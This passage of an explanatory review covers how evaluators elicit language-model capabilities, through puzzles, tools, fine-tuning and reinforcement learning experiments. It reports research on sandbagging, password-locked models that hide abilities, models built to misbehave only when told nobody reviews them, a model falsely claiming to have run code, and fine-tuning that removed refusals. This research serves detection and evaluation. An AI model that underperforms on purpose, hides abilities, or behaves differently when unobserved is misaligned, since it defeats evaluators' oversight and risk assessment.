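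Shojaee and colleagues had also supplied a method for solving the puzzle, and took its failure to help as further evidence of a limitation in reasoning. Sinha and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that the models already had the plan but failed to carry it out. Their explanation fits the result well, since giving the models a plan they already had should make no difference. The form of the help may also have mattered. Shojaee and colleagues gave a recursive procedure, which requires keeping track of many unfinished steps, whereas Meyerson's model could choose each move from the current position and the last move.

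For a second puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap places, the Apple researchers gave models a procedure for trying moves and backing out of dead ends. A model following it still has to search for the solution, so the test is weak evidence of whether it can carry out a known plan. *LEAD* (2026) describes a better design for both puzzles. The prompt contains the best strategy, and the model writes down the position after every move, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the position.

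The two sides therefore disagree partly about what reasoning includes. The Apple results show that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in writing, but not that they were unable to work out what to do. The later experiments support trouble with execution as an explanation for the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, but this explanation is less convincing for the river puzzle, where models failed within a few moves.

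Newer models can carry out much longer procedures. On the adding task, GPT-5 could complete 2,176 steps in one reply at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, and again found that accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain puzzle size. Developers have released stronger models since, so these size limits are probably out of date.

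Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with a real method should get worse gradually, so a sharp drop suggests that it relies on rules of thumb. But they also give the formula *p*<sup>n</sup> for the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi, where *p* is the chance of getting each move right and n is the number of moves, and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. A person who knew the method perfectly but slipped on one move in a hundred would show the same drop. The kind of mistake a model makes is more informative than how sharply its performance drops.

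### When a tool does the work

Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that this no longer tests reasoning. They compare listing the moves to an exam where students must integrate by hand to show that they understand the method. Writing a program for this puzzle is also a common textbook exercise, so a model may remember the solution.

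Whether a tool is fair depends on the target skill. Different kinds of help with the Tower of Hanoi leave the model with different work to do:

| Help | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| A program records the position after each move | Find a method and choose the moves |
| The prompt contains the method | Carry it out and keep track of the position |
| A computer runs a program that the model writes | Know or find a method and express it correctly |
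| A ready-made program solves the puzzle | Recognise the puzzle and enter it correctly |

Testers can reasonably let a model write a program to compensate for its trouble with long lists if they want to measure whether it can find a method. This doesn't work if they want to measure whether the model can carry out a method without mistakes, because the computer carries it out instead. To make it less likely that the model succeeds by recalling a program from memory, the tester could change the rules so that the usual program no longer works.

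Tools that only store information are easier to defend. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) let models use a table of the remaining possibilities in a deduction game. The table substantially improved results overall, but GPT-4o mini drew wrong conclusions about as often with it as without it. Keeping the table can require some deduction, so the tester needs to check whether the model or the tool crosses out possibilities.

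Even a suitable tool can change how a model solves a problem. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), tools raised final scores by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the models' written reasoning became shallower, and less coherent the more they used the tools. This may not matter if the tester only wants correct answers, but a tester who wants to know whether a model can construct an argument should score the argument too.

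A model may also call a tool and ignore the result. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that could use tools to inspect images. In many cases, the models did not use the evidence the tools returned, and a minority of cases accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. A higher score with a tool therefore does not by itself show that the tool supplied a missing skill. Researchers can test this by changing what the tool returns. If a tool reports the wrong position of the disks and the model's next move stays the same, the model was probably not relying on the tool to track them.

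## Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches one

Unlike prompts and tools, fine-tuning changes a language model's parameters. If a model fails a test but passes after training on some examples, it may have had the ability all along, or it may have learned it from the examples. Gelman faced the same ambiguity with children who passed Piaget's tests after very little instruction. With models, the distinction has practical consequences because some of the abilities evaluators test for are dangerous.

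### Why evaluators train the models they test

Evaluators may want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A low score is only weak evidence that it couldn't, because the model may have refused to answer, the evaluators may not have found a prompt that works, or the model may have *sandbagged*, meaning that it did worse on the test than it could have. Training the model on good answers may overcome all of these problems, even if the evaluators don't know which one caused the low score.

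If anyone can download a model's parameters, attackers can fine-tune it themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI prepared for this before releasing its open model gpt-oss. The researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as it could be made by an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions.

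On one set of long written questions about biology, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model did better than human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. They also tested a version trained only to stop refusing, which helps separate the two. The released model could presumably have done anything this version can do if it had not refused. The rest of the gain came from the biology training, which may have revealed some abilities and taught others. The biology-trained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had made training examples for this task.

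OpenAI did not need to know whether fine-tuning had taught the ability or revealed it, because an attacker could repeat the training either way. The distinction matters more for a model that people can use only through prompts. If fine-tuning revealed the ability, one of these users may find a prompt that also reveals it, but if fine-tuning taught the ability, the model they are using does not have it.

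Government testers also worry about underestimating models. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as improving prompts, providing tools and choosing the best of several answers. It cites research in which such techniques improved results as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training would have. The institute's checklist includes setting a proper baseline, allowing for differences between the training and test material, and keeping test answers out of the training data.

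Choosing training material is hard because it can be too similar to the test or too different from it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of testing whether a model can misbehave only when it sees the date 2024. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn this from direct training, so success afterwards would be weak evidence that the model could already do it. Training on less similar tasks avoids teaching the answer, but a sandbagging model may then do well in training and still fail the test. Any such test also assumes that the model cannot influence its own training, since a model that could might keep an ability hidden.

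### Hiding an ability and looking for it

Researchers can check how well fine-tuning reveals abilities by starting with a model whose abilities they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

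They say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not supply the ability. For translating French words, the prompt may include an instruction to act as a professional translator, but not a French–English dictionary. A password counts as a reasonable prompt because it contains no information about how to write a program or solve an equation. So if the model can do something with the password, it could already do it before the fine-tuning.

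The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and for most tasks they imitated a weak model with 1 billion. The tasks included 3,837 programming problems and 12,500 mathematics problems. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution cannot teach a model mathematics, so this training must mostly have revealed an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

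The recovery also spread to material outside the training examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked both programming and mathematics in one model, training on either could restore the other, even when the two had different passwords. But training on subjects they had never locked did little to restore the locked ones.

Fine-tuning did not always restore a model's full performance. Models that had to explain the mistake in a piece of code never recovered fully when fine-tuned on reference explanations, probably because they could not imitate them well. In many cases, training on answers from a mediocre model left performance well below the hidden level, and adding more of these answers did not help. An evaluator with only mediocre answers to train on could therefore underestimate a model that is capable of better ones.

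The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, with no good answers for the model to copy. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a right answer because it was imitating a very weak model. When the locked model produced random tokens, the method failed completely because there was nothing to reward.

A password is an artificial way to hide an ability, and fine-tuning may undo it unusually easily because fine-tuning put it there. To check this, the researchers trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. These models took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still few. Natural obstacles may be more complicated than a password, and an ability that no one has recently trained may be harder to bring back.

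In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to find. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they made models whose internal activity was disrupted when the password was missing. Prompting restored the ability to answer multiple-choice questions in both kinds of model, but steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity, did not. Only fine-tuning restored the more strongly locked models' ability to program.

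These two studies test whether fine-tuning finds an ability the model already has. An evaluator also needs to know how much the same training improves a model that isn't hiding an ability. The comparison groups in the experiments with children served the same purpose. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a test that included models that weren't hiding an ability. One team trained five models, some to underperform on certain evaluations and others as decoys, and a second team used ten methods to work out which were which.

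Neither reading the models' answers nor prompting them to admit to underperforming helped identify the sandbagging models. Training on one example from the evaluation restored full performance in every case, but it also improved the decoys, so an improvement did not reliably identify a sandbagging model. Training on a related evaluation caught some of the sandbagging models but missed those that underperformed only on selected tasks.

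This may be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do after training, since the hidden ability came back each time. To find out whether the model was hiding something, an evaluator has to compare its gain with that of a similar model that was hiding nothing. Even then, the decoys' improvement is hard to interpret. They may have learned something new, or they may have had ordinary weaknesses, such as answering in the wrong format, that one example was enough to correct.

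### Counting how much the model learned

Another approach is to measure how much information a model had to learn from the training examples. A model that already had the ability should need little. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this information in bits.

The count uses the model's *loss*, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the correct answer. In bits, the loss is −log<sub>2</sub>(*p*), where *p* is that probability. A correct answer with a probability of 25% costs 2 bits, one with 50% costs 1 bit and one with 93% costs about 0.1 bits. *Excess description length* adds up the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, then subtracts the final loss on test questions once for every training example:

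EDL = (ℓ<sub>1</sub> + ℓ<sub>2</sub> + … + ℓ<sub>n</sub>) − *n* × L<sub>test</sub>

Here ℓ<sub>1</sub> is the loss on the first example, *n* is the number of examples and L<sub>test</sub> is the average test loss after training. The model may go through the examples several times, but only the first pass counts towards the sum.

Suppose that two models each train on four examples and finish with a test loss of 0.1 bits:

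| | First example | Second | Third | Fourth | Sum | Final loss × 4 | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 bit |
| Model B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 bits |

The two models start and finish at the same level, so testing them only before and after training would not distinguish them. Model A made most of its improvement after a single example, which suggests that it already had the ability. Model B improved slowly and took in almost three times as much information as Model A.

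The name comes from an imagined exchange in which Alice and Bob have identical copies of the untrained model and the same list of questions. Alice also has the answers and wants Bob to be able to train the same model. She sends the answers one at a time, and both train their copies after each one. The better their models predict the next answer, the fewer bits she needs to send it. The sum of the losses is the length of her whole message. Subtracting the bits she would still need to send that many new answers using the trained model leaves what the model has absorbed.

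Donoway and colleagues also look at how the count changes with more training data. If training reveals an ability, the bits absorbed per example should fall as the number of examples grows. If it teaches one, they should rise at first. The two models above show this pattern if we assume that a model which stopped training early would have a test loss equal to its loss on the next example:

| Examples used | Model A, total | Model A, per example | Model B, total | Model B, per example |
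|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 2.9 | 0.73 |

Memorising the training answers does not add to the count. If the answers to yes-or-no questions are random, a sensible model has a loss of 1 bit on each training example and 1 bit on each test question, however long it trains. With four examples, the count is 4 − 4 = 0. Researchers can therefore use random answers to check whether they have set up the measurement correctly.

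The count depends on how the researcher trains the model. A lower learning rate makes each example change the parameters less, so the losses fall more slowly and their sum is larger. Model A could then look like Model B. A result of 2.9 bits therefore means little unless it is compared with a result from the same training method.

### New formats and simple rules

Donoway and colleagues also work through several invented learning problems, which they call toy models. Two of these show how the count can mislead.

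In one case, the model has to learn an answer format as well as the ability itself. Suppose it must write "The answer is" followed by one of four letters, and the unfamiliar wording adds 3 bits to the loss on the first example only. The model guesses the letter at random, which adds 2 bits every time. Its losses on four examples are then 5, 2, 2 and 2, and its final test loss is 2. The excess description length is 11 − 8 = 3 bits, so the excess per example falls from 3 bits after one example to 0.75 after four. It would also fall if training were revealing an ability, but here the model is still guessing the letter at the end.

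If the model later began to learn which letters were right, the bits per example could rise again, but a researcher with few examples might never see this. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself. Here that gives 8 − 8 = 0, which correctly shows that the model learned nothing about the questions. Researchers can also teach the format beforehand or show it in the prompt, so that it is no longer a task demand during the measurement.

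In the other toy model, the learner can identify a rule from one example. Suppose a model can add, subtract, multiply and divide, but has not learned which of these a made-up symbol ★ stands for. It is given the example 6 ★ 2 = 12. The four operations would give 8, 4, 12 and 3, so the correct answer had a probability of 25% and took 2 bits to encode. The model can now treat ★ as multiplication and answer any number of new questions. Two bits were enough because the example only had to select an ability the model already had.

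Donoway and colleagues use this to explain how a tiny amount of training can reveal a broad ability. But a learner may also pick up a new rule from one example if the rule is simple enough. A model that has never seen anyone write answers backwards might learn to do so at once if it can already reverse a string of digits. Needing only a few examples therefore shows that the model lacked little, but it may still have lacked something. The same doubt applied to Gelman's reading of the conservation experiments.

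The count can also be small because an ability matters for few test questions. A rule that saves 1 bit on one question in a hundred lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits. An evaluator looking for a rare but dangerous ability should measure it on questions that need it, because a broad test could make even extensive teaching look minor.

### How little training is enough

An earlier paper led by Donoway, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), limited the training in another way, by letting fine-tuning change only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters. Changing 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a model in which fine-tuning could change every parameter. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters, which is still a tiny share of a model with billions.

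If each parameter takes up 32 bits, ten of them can store at most 320 bits, about as much as forty characters of plain text, so most of what the model needed for the improved answers must have been in the parameters that stayed the same. However, "up to half" describes the best results, and part of the recovered difference may have come from learning the answer format. Recovering the other half took many more parameters, so that training may have taught the model something new.

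If revealing an ability takes fewer parameters than teaching one, limiting how many parameters fine-tuning can change should help to tell the two apart. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They point out that developers audit their leading models before release, typically by prompting them and reading the responses, which can miss behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances.

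The researchers trained five models that each had a hidden fault, such as failing to warn users of obvious dangers. The fault appeared only when the instructions said that nobody would review the responses. Each faulty model had a control model that never showed the fault. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the faults, either through prompts or by writing the start of the response, but none distinguished the faulty models from the controls. They then trained all ten models on 450 blatant examples of the relevant fault, without the instructions that normally triggered it. When training could change only 5% of the parameters, every faulty model showed more of its fault than its control did.

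The result depended on how many parameters training could change. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with too many, the controls did equally well. For most faults, the difference was largest at 3% to 10% of the parameters, but for a model that left tasks unfinished, it was largest at 10% to 50%.

Kane and colleagues also tried the method on a fault that nobody had introduced on purpose. An earlier search had found prompts that made the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When training could change only 5% of the parameters, the model's score for false claims reached 64% of its score under unrestricted training. For the other two behaviours, the figure was 0%. This fits the earlier search, but the behaviours may also differ in how hard they are to learn. Safety training, for instance,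 may make a model particularly resistant to recommending drugs. The comparisons between faulty and control models avoid this problem because both had to learn the same thing.

All of this concerns models' tendencies rather than their abilities, since any of these models could have left out a warning. The researchers also have not established how often the method would miss a hidden fault or report one that does not exist. Still, the result supports a principle for testing abilities. Evaluators should train a model enough to reveal an ability it already has, but not so much that any similar model would learn it, and they need control models to find that point.

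*Bits That Count* (2026) applies excess description length to abilities and reports that models needed orders of magnitude less information when training revealed an ability than when it taught one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to unlock much of a model's best performance. The tests covered several model families and tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

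Comparing different tasks leaves open whether some are just easier to learn. *Bits That Count* therefore also reports controlled experiments, in which the pattern depended on whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. In one such experiment, Donoway and colleagues taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, before training it on a task that had previously required a lot of teaching. The task then needed only about a tenth to a hundredth as much information, and the bits per example followed the pattern for a revealed ability.

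This is stronger evidence than the comparisons between tasks, because the researchers changed the model's prior knowledge themselves. It is also the closest equivalent to Siegler's encoding training, which made the same balance-scale lessons work for five-year-olds. But a model that can already multiply in one notation may have learned nearly all of the target skill before the measurement starts. The first round of training may have taught what the second appears to reveal, as with the children who saw carrying demonstrated in a dozen worked sums. The count measures how much the model had left to learn when fine-tuning began, but it can't show where the rest of the skill came from.

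### Two kinds or a scale

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue that training reveals an ability if it makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce in practice, and creates one if it lets the model give answers it could not produce in practice before. On their account, the distinction depends on how hard someone is prepared to look for those answers.

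Making existing answers more likely can have a dramatic effect. In their account, training that stays close to the original model multiplies the probability of each answer and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability ∝ old probability × e<sup>R/β</sup>

R is the reward for the answer, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of a right answer by e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. A model that was right once in a thousand attempts will then be right about 96% of the time, although training has only changed how often it gives an answer it could already give.

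An answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but language models give some tiny probability to almost any string of words, so a boundary at zero would exclude almost nothing. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce with a limited number of attempts and limited computing. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts has about a 1% chance of producing a right answer in ten attempts, and about a 63% chance in a thousand. An evaluator with a small budget would say that training created the ability, while one with a large budget would say that training revealed it.

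Before fine-tuning, a model may give the right answer reliably, give it rarely, be able to reach it only through a series of unlikely steps, or be unable to reach it at all. In the first two cases, training reveals an ability, and in the last it has to teach one. The third case is borderline, because more computing or a useful tool could change the classification. The same training method can reveal an ability in one case and teach one in another, so knowing the method is not enough to tell which happened. Good examples can carry information that the model lacked, while rewards may only strengthen what it already does.

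A scale is therefore the better description, although "revealed" and "taught" remain useful names for its ends. Some cases in the experiments with passwords and with random parameters were close to the "revealed" end. The large differences in *Bits That Count* may not be typical, because researchers who want to show a contrast tend to choose clear examples. We can't tell from such examples how many ordinary cases of fine-tuning fall in between.

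Fine-tuning can both teach and reveal ability when a model lacks only one prerequisite. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the model succeeds at each of nine steps 90% of the time but at the tenth only once in a thousand attempts. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole task about once in 2,600 attempts. Teaching the tenth step until it also works 90% of the time raises the success rate on the whole task to 35%. Fine-tuning taught one step and revealed the model's existing ability at the other nine, though a test of the whole task would make it look as if it had created the ability from almost nothing.

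Excess description length would probably put this model near the "revealed" end, because there was little to learn and every training example gave practice in the missing step. The result is less clear if the prerequisite matters for only some of the questions. In another of the toy models from Donoway and colleagues, a task depends on a number of separate facts, each training example shows one of them at random, and the model learns a fact once it has seen it. Suppose that there are ten facts and that learning one saves 1 bit whenever it comes up:

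| Training examples | Bits per example, all ten facts missing | Bits per example, one fact missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 18 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

With enough examples, the total approaches 10 bits for the model that lacked everything and 1 bit for the model that lacked one fact. The second model's small total suggests that training mostly revealed an ability. But the bits per example rise and then fall for both models, which is supposed to be the sign of teaching. The two signs conflict for the second model because it did lack something, but only one fact.

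Researchers can investigate such a case more directly by training one copy of the model only on the suspected component, with no examples of the full task, and another copy on something unrelated. If only the first copy then succeeds at the full task, the model already had the other skills and could combine them. If the first copy fails, the researchers should check that it learned the component. If it did, they can train both copies on the full task and compare their excess description lengths. A much smaller value for the first copy would mean that the component was part of what was missing, and that value would show how much the model still had to learn about the rest of the task, including how to combine the steps.

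## Teaching component skills before reinforcement learning

An experimenter can invent component skills that a language model cannot have seen before, teach them to only some copies of the model, and then give every copy the same further training. Several groups have used this freedom to study reinforcement learning, because researchers disagree about whether it teaches models anything new.

### The dispute

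Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their measure was *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, this is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>

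A model that is right once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%.

The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

It may seem odd that training could make a model more accurate and yet able to solve fewer problems. Suppose a model has a 5% chance on each of ten problems, and training raises this to 90% on eight of them but lowers it to zero on the other two:

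| | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 96% |
| After training | 72% | 80% |

With enough attempts, a model may also reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models had solved. On a school mathematics benchmark, the original model had solved 25 questions that it usually got wrong, 24 of them with at least one properly reasoned solution. Programs are harder to get right by luck because they have to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's answers could add them.

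Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, object that these tests were almost certain to come out as they did, because a model that can already solve most of the problems given enough attempts has little new to learn from reinforcement learning. They wanted problems that the model could not already solve but whose component skills it had.

The researchers invented 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One function puts brackets around every character, and another removes repeated characters. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B each function separately. They showed the model the definitions while it worked through examples, then trained it on its correct answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each function did.

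In the second stage, the model had to apply one function to the result of another. The researchers rewarded only the final answer. They trained the model on pairs drawn from some of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others, each of which it had practised only on its own.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
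| Imitating correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

More practice on single functions barely improved the model's ability to combine them, although the model got single functions right about 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning on pairs improved its results even on problems with three functions, which it had never practised. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the original grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found. Before this training, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored part of the problem. Afterwards this mistake disappeared, and the most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

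Yuan and colleagues then tried a transfer test that comes close to the four-group design used with children. In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Some models learned the basics of Countdown in the first stage and some did not. All the reinforcement learning was on strings:

| Learned the basics of Countdown | Reinforcement learning on strings | Correct with three numbers |
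|---|---|---|
| No | Single functions and pairs | Failed completely |
| Yes | None | About 17% |
| Yes | Single functions only | About 20% |
| Yes | Single functions and pairs | 35% |

The third row is a useful control because it shows that extra training on strings alone added only about 3 points. Practice at combining functions added much more, but only for a model that already had the component skills for the new game. This result comes from a single model and a single pair of tasks, and with a success rate of 35%, other missing skills could still explain many of the failures.

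### Two operations on five digits

The two groups may both be right about the problems they studied. Yuan's model could already solve many of the pairs given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning had some successes to reward. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, examined what happens when a model knows the components but almost never combines them.

Qu used two operations on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping the tens digit if the result is above nine. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. A program checked every intermediate string and the final answer, and the model earned a reward only if all were right.

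Three small models took part, with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Qu taught some copies of each model F alone and others both F and G. Some copies then also studied 100 or 300 worked combinations. Every copy made 64 attempts at each of 150 new problems, went through the same reinforcement learning, and took the test again. These are the success rates on a single attempt, before and after reinforcement learning:

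| What the model had learned first | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3%, then 17% | 0.1%, then 23% | 0.5%, then 40% |
| F and G | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 48% | 0%, then 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6%, then 45% | 55%, then 98% | 5%, then 31% |
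| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75%, then 99% | 96%, then 99% | 19%, then 87% |

The models that had learned only F gained nothing from reinforcement learning. Those that had learned both operations could carry out each almost perfectly, but before reinforcement learning none solved any problem that combined the two. Two of the three still solved none afterwards. Reinforcement learning probably had no successes to reward, as with the password-locked models that produced random tokens.

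Gemma was the exception, rising from 0 to 0.476. Qu later found in the training records that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would all fail about 64% of the time, so the zero is unsurprising. Even a model with a success rate of one in 10,000 would score zero about 38% of the time. The test before training was therefore too small to show which of the three models would learn.

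The rows with 100 combinations come closest to Siegler's balance-scale experiment. The same 100 worked examples did not help models that had not learned G, but they enabled all three models that had learned it to benefit from reinforcement learning. No group practised an irrelevant operation in place of G, so extra practice with strings of digits may explain part of the difference. It probably does not explain much, because one set of models stayed at exactly zero.

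The models learned a good deal from the worked examples alone. After 100 of them, Gemma was already right 55% of the time, before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable and, where they had started low, also increased the number of problems they could solve within 64 attempts. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with both operations and 100 combinations, the share solved within 64 attempts rose from 7% to 32%. Qwen3-1.7B with 300 combinations could already solve 89% of the problems within 64 attempts, and most of its gain was on the first attempt, much as Yue and colleagues would expect.

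### Measuring a model before training it

Qu proposes two measurements that researchers could make before they start reinforcement learning. One is how well the model performs the weakest of the component skills when tested on each separately. If it carries out three steps correctly 99%, 95% and 60% of the time, the score is 60%. The other measurement is pass@k on the full problem, with *k* as large as the researchers can afford. Together they define three states:

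| Weakest component skill | Full solutions | State | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Fairly common | Amplification | Reinforcement learning |
| Strong | Rare or absent | Composition-limited | Worked combinations, partial solutions or rewards for single steps |
| Weak | Rare or absent | Acquisition-limited | Teaching the missing component skills |

A model could also appear to solve the full problem while failing one of its components. Qu treats this as a sign of a problem with the list of skills or the tests. The model may, for instance, be using another method or have memorised the answers.

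The score on the weakest component skill is a convenient summary, but it doesn't account for the length of the task. Small errors add up over many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that scores 90% on that component could seem to have trouble combining skills when it is only making occasional slips.

The same problem affects another test Qu suggests, in which researchers give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measure how much more often it finishes. A large improvement is meant to suggest that the model has trouble combining skills, but it can also occur simply because the model has fewer chances to go wrong. For example, a model that performs each of four steps correctly 90% of the time would improve from 66% to 90% if it were given the first three. Researchers would need to compare the improvement they measure with the improvement expected from the model's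 accuracy on each step.

In Qu's results, whether a model could already solve full problems predicted improvement much better than whether it could perform both operations separately. All nine models that solved at least one test problem beforehand improved, and eight of the nine that solved none did not, so this measure was right in 17 of 18 cases. Predicting improvement for every model that could perform both operations separately would have been right in 13. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that testing the components improves the prediction. Testing them may still help in choosing a remedy, since a researcher can't tell from a score of zero on full problems whether to teach G or combinations.

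Three of the wrong predictions come from one result. The models that learned F and then studied 300 combinations saw G only inside those combinations. When Qu asked them to perform G by itself, they were right at most 1% of the time. Yet they sometimes used G correctly in full solutions, and reinforcement learning raised their success rate to between 17% and 40%. Luck or a shortcut is unlikely to explain these successes, because the program checked the string after every step.

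On the separate test, these models appeared to lack a prerequisite that they were visibly using. Perhaps they did not recognise a request for a single operation because it looked so unlike their training examples, in which case the test itself had added a task demand. Or they may have learned G only as a step in the middle of a sequence. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with their separate test of finding first letters. A fairer test of G would put it in a normal sequence and score only that step.

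### Combining skills as a prerequisite of its own

Two of Qu's models had every component skill on the list and still learned nothing, which suggests that the list omitted a necessary skill. A model also has to learn to choose the next operation and pass the result to it. The children who could exchange ten cubes for a bar as a separate exercise, but forgot to when writing down a number, had a similar problem.

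Other experiments have found the same gap. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning and often scored above 69% on each, but they mostly failed problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues think this happened because nothing in the training rewarded combining skills. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on combined tasks also improved the single skills, but practice on single skills was not always enough for combined tasks.

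*Select and Improve* (2026) seems to contradict Yuan's group. Its models had learned to solve single algebra problems and were then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems, each depending on the last. Models that had seen worked examples of two-part chains improved substantially, while models that had seen none did not improve. The results may differ because Yuan's model started training on pairs, which it sometimes solved already. If a model passes a result on correctly only 5% of the time, it will succeed about once in 20 attempts at a pair but only once in 160,000 attempts at a chain of five. Reinforcement learning can build on the first rate, but at the second there will probably be no successes to reinforce.

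Some skills also combine more easily than others. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that learned to write programs simulating moving objects. After reinforcement learning, they solved 60–70% of problems with new combinations of features, such as a box that both rotates and moves, up from almost none. The paper's explanation is that a programmer can often combine two features by joining two pieces of code, whereas many mathematics problems require a new idea about how to use two skills together.

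How a model learned the component skills also matters. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model from scratch on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew everything it had seen. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at single replacements and later began to merge several into one valid step, which it reused on other problems. This depended on whether pretraining had organised the replacements into procedures that reinforcement learning could shorten.

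The trained model solved problems that the original rarely solved even with far more attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same with an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, it found shortened solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. This is good evidence against the view that reinforcement learning never extends what a model can do in practice. However, both models occasionally succeeded before training, and on Li and Liu's account, the boundary between rarely and never succeeding depends on how many attempts a researcher can run.

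### Two known facts and one answer

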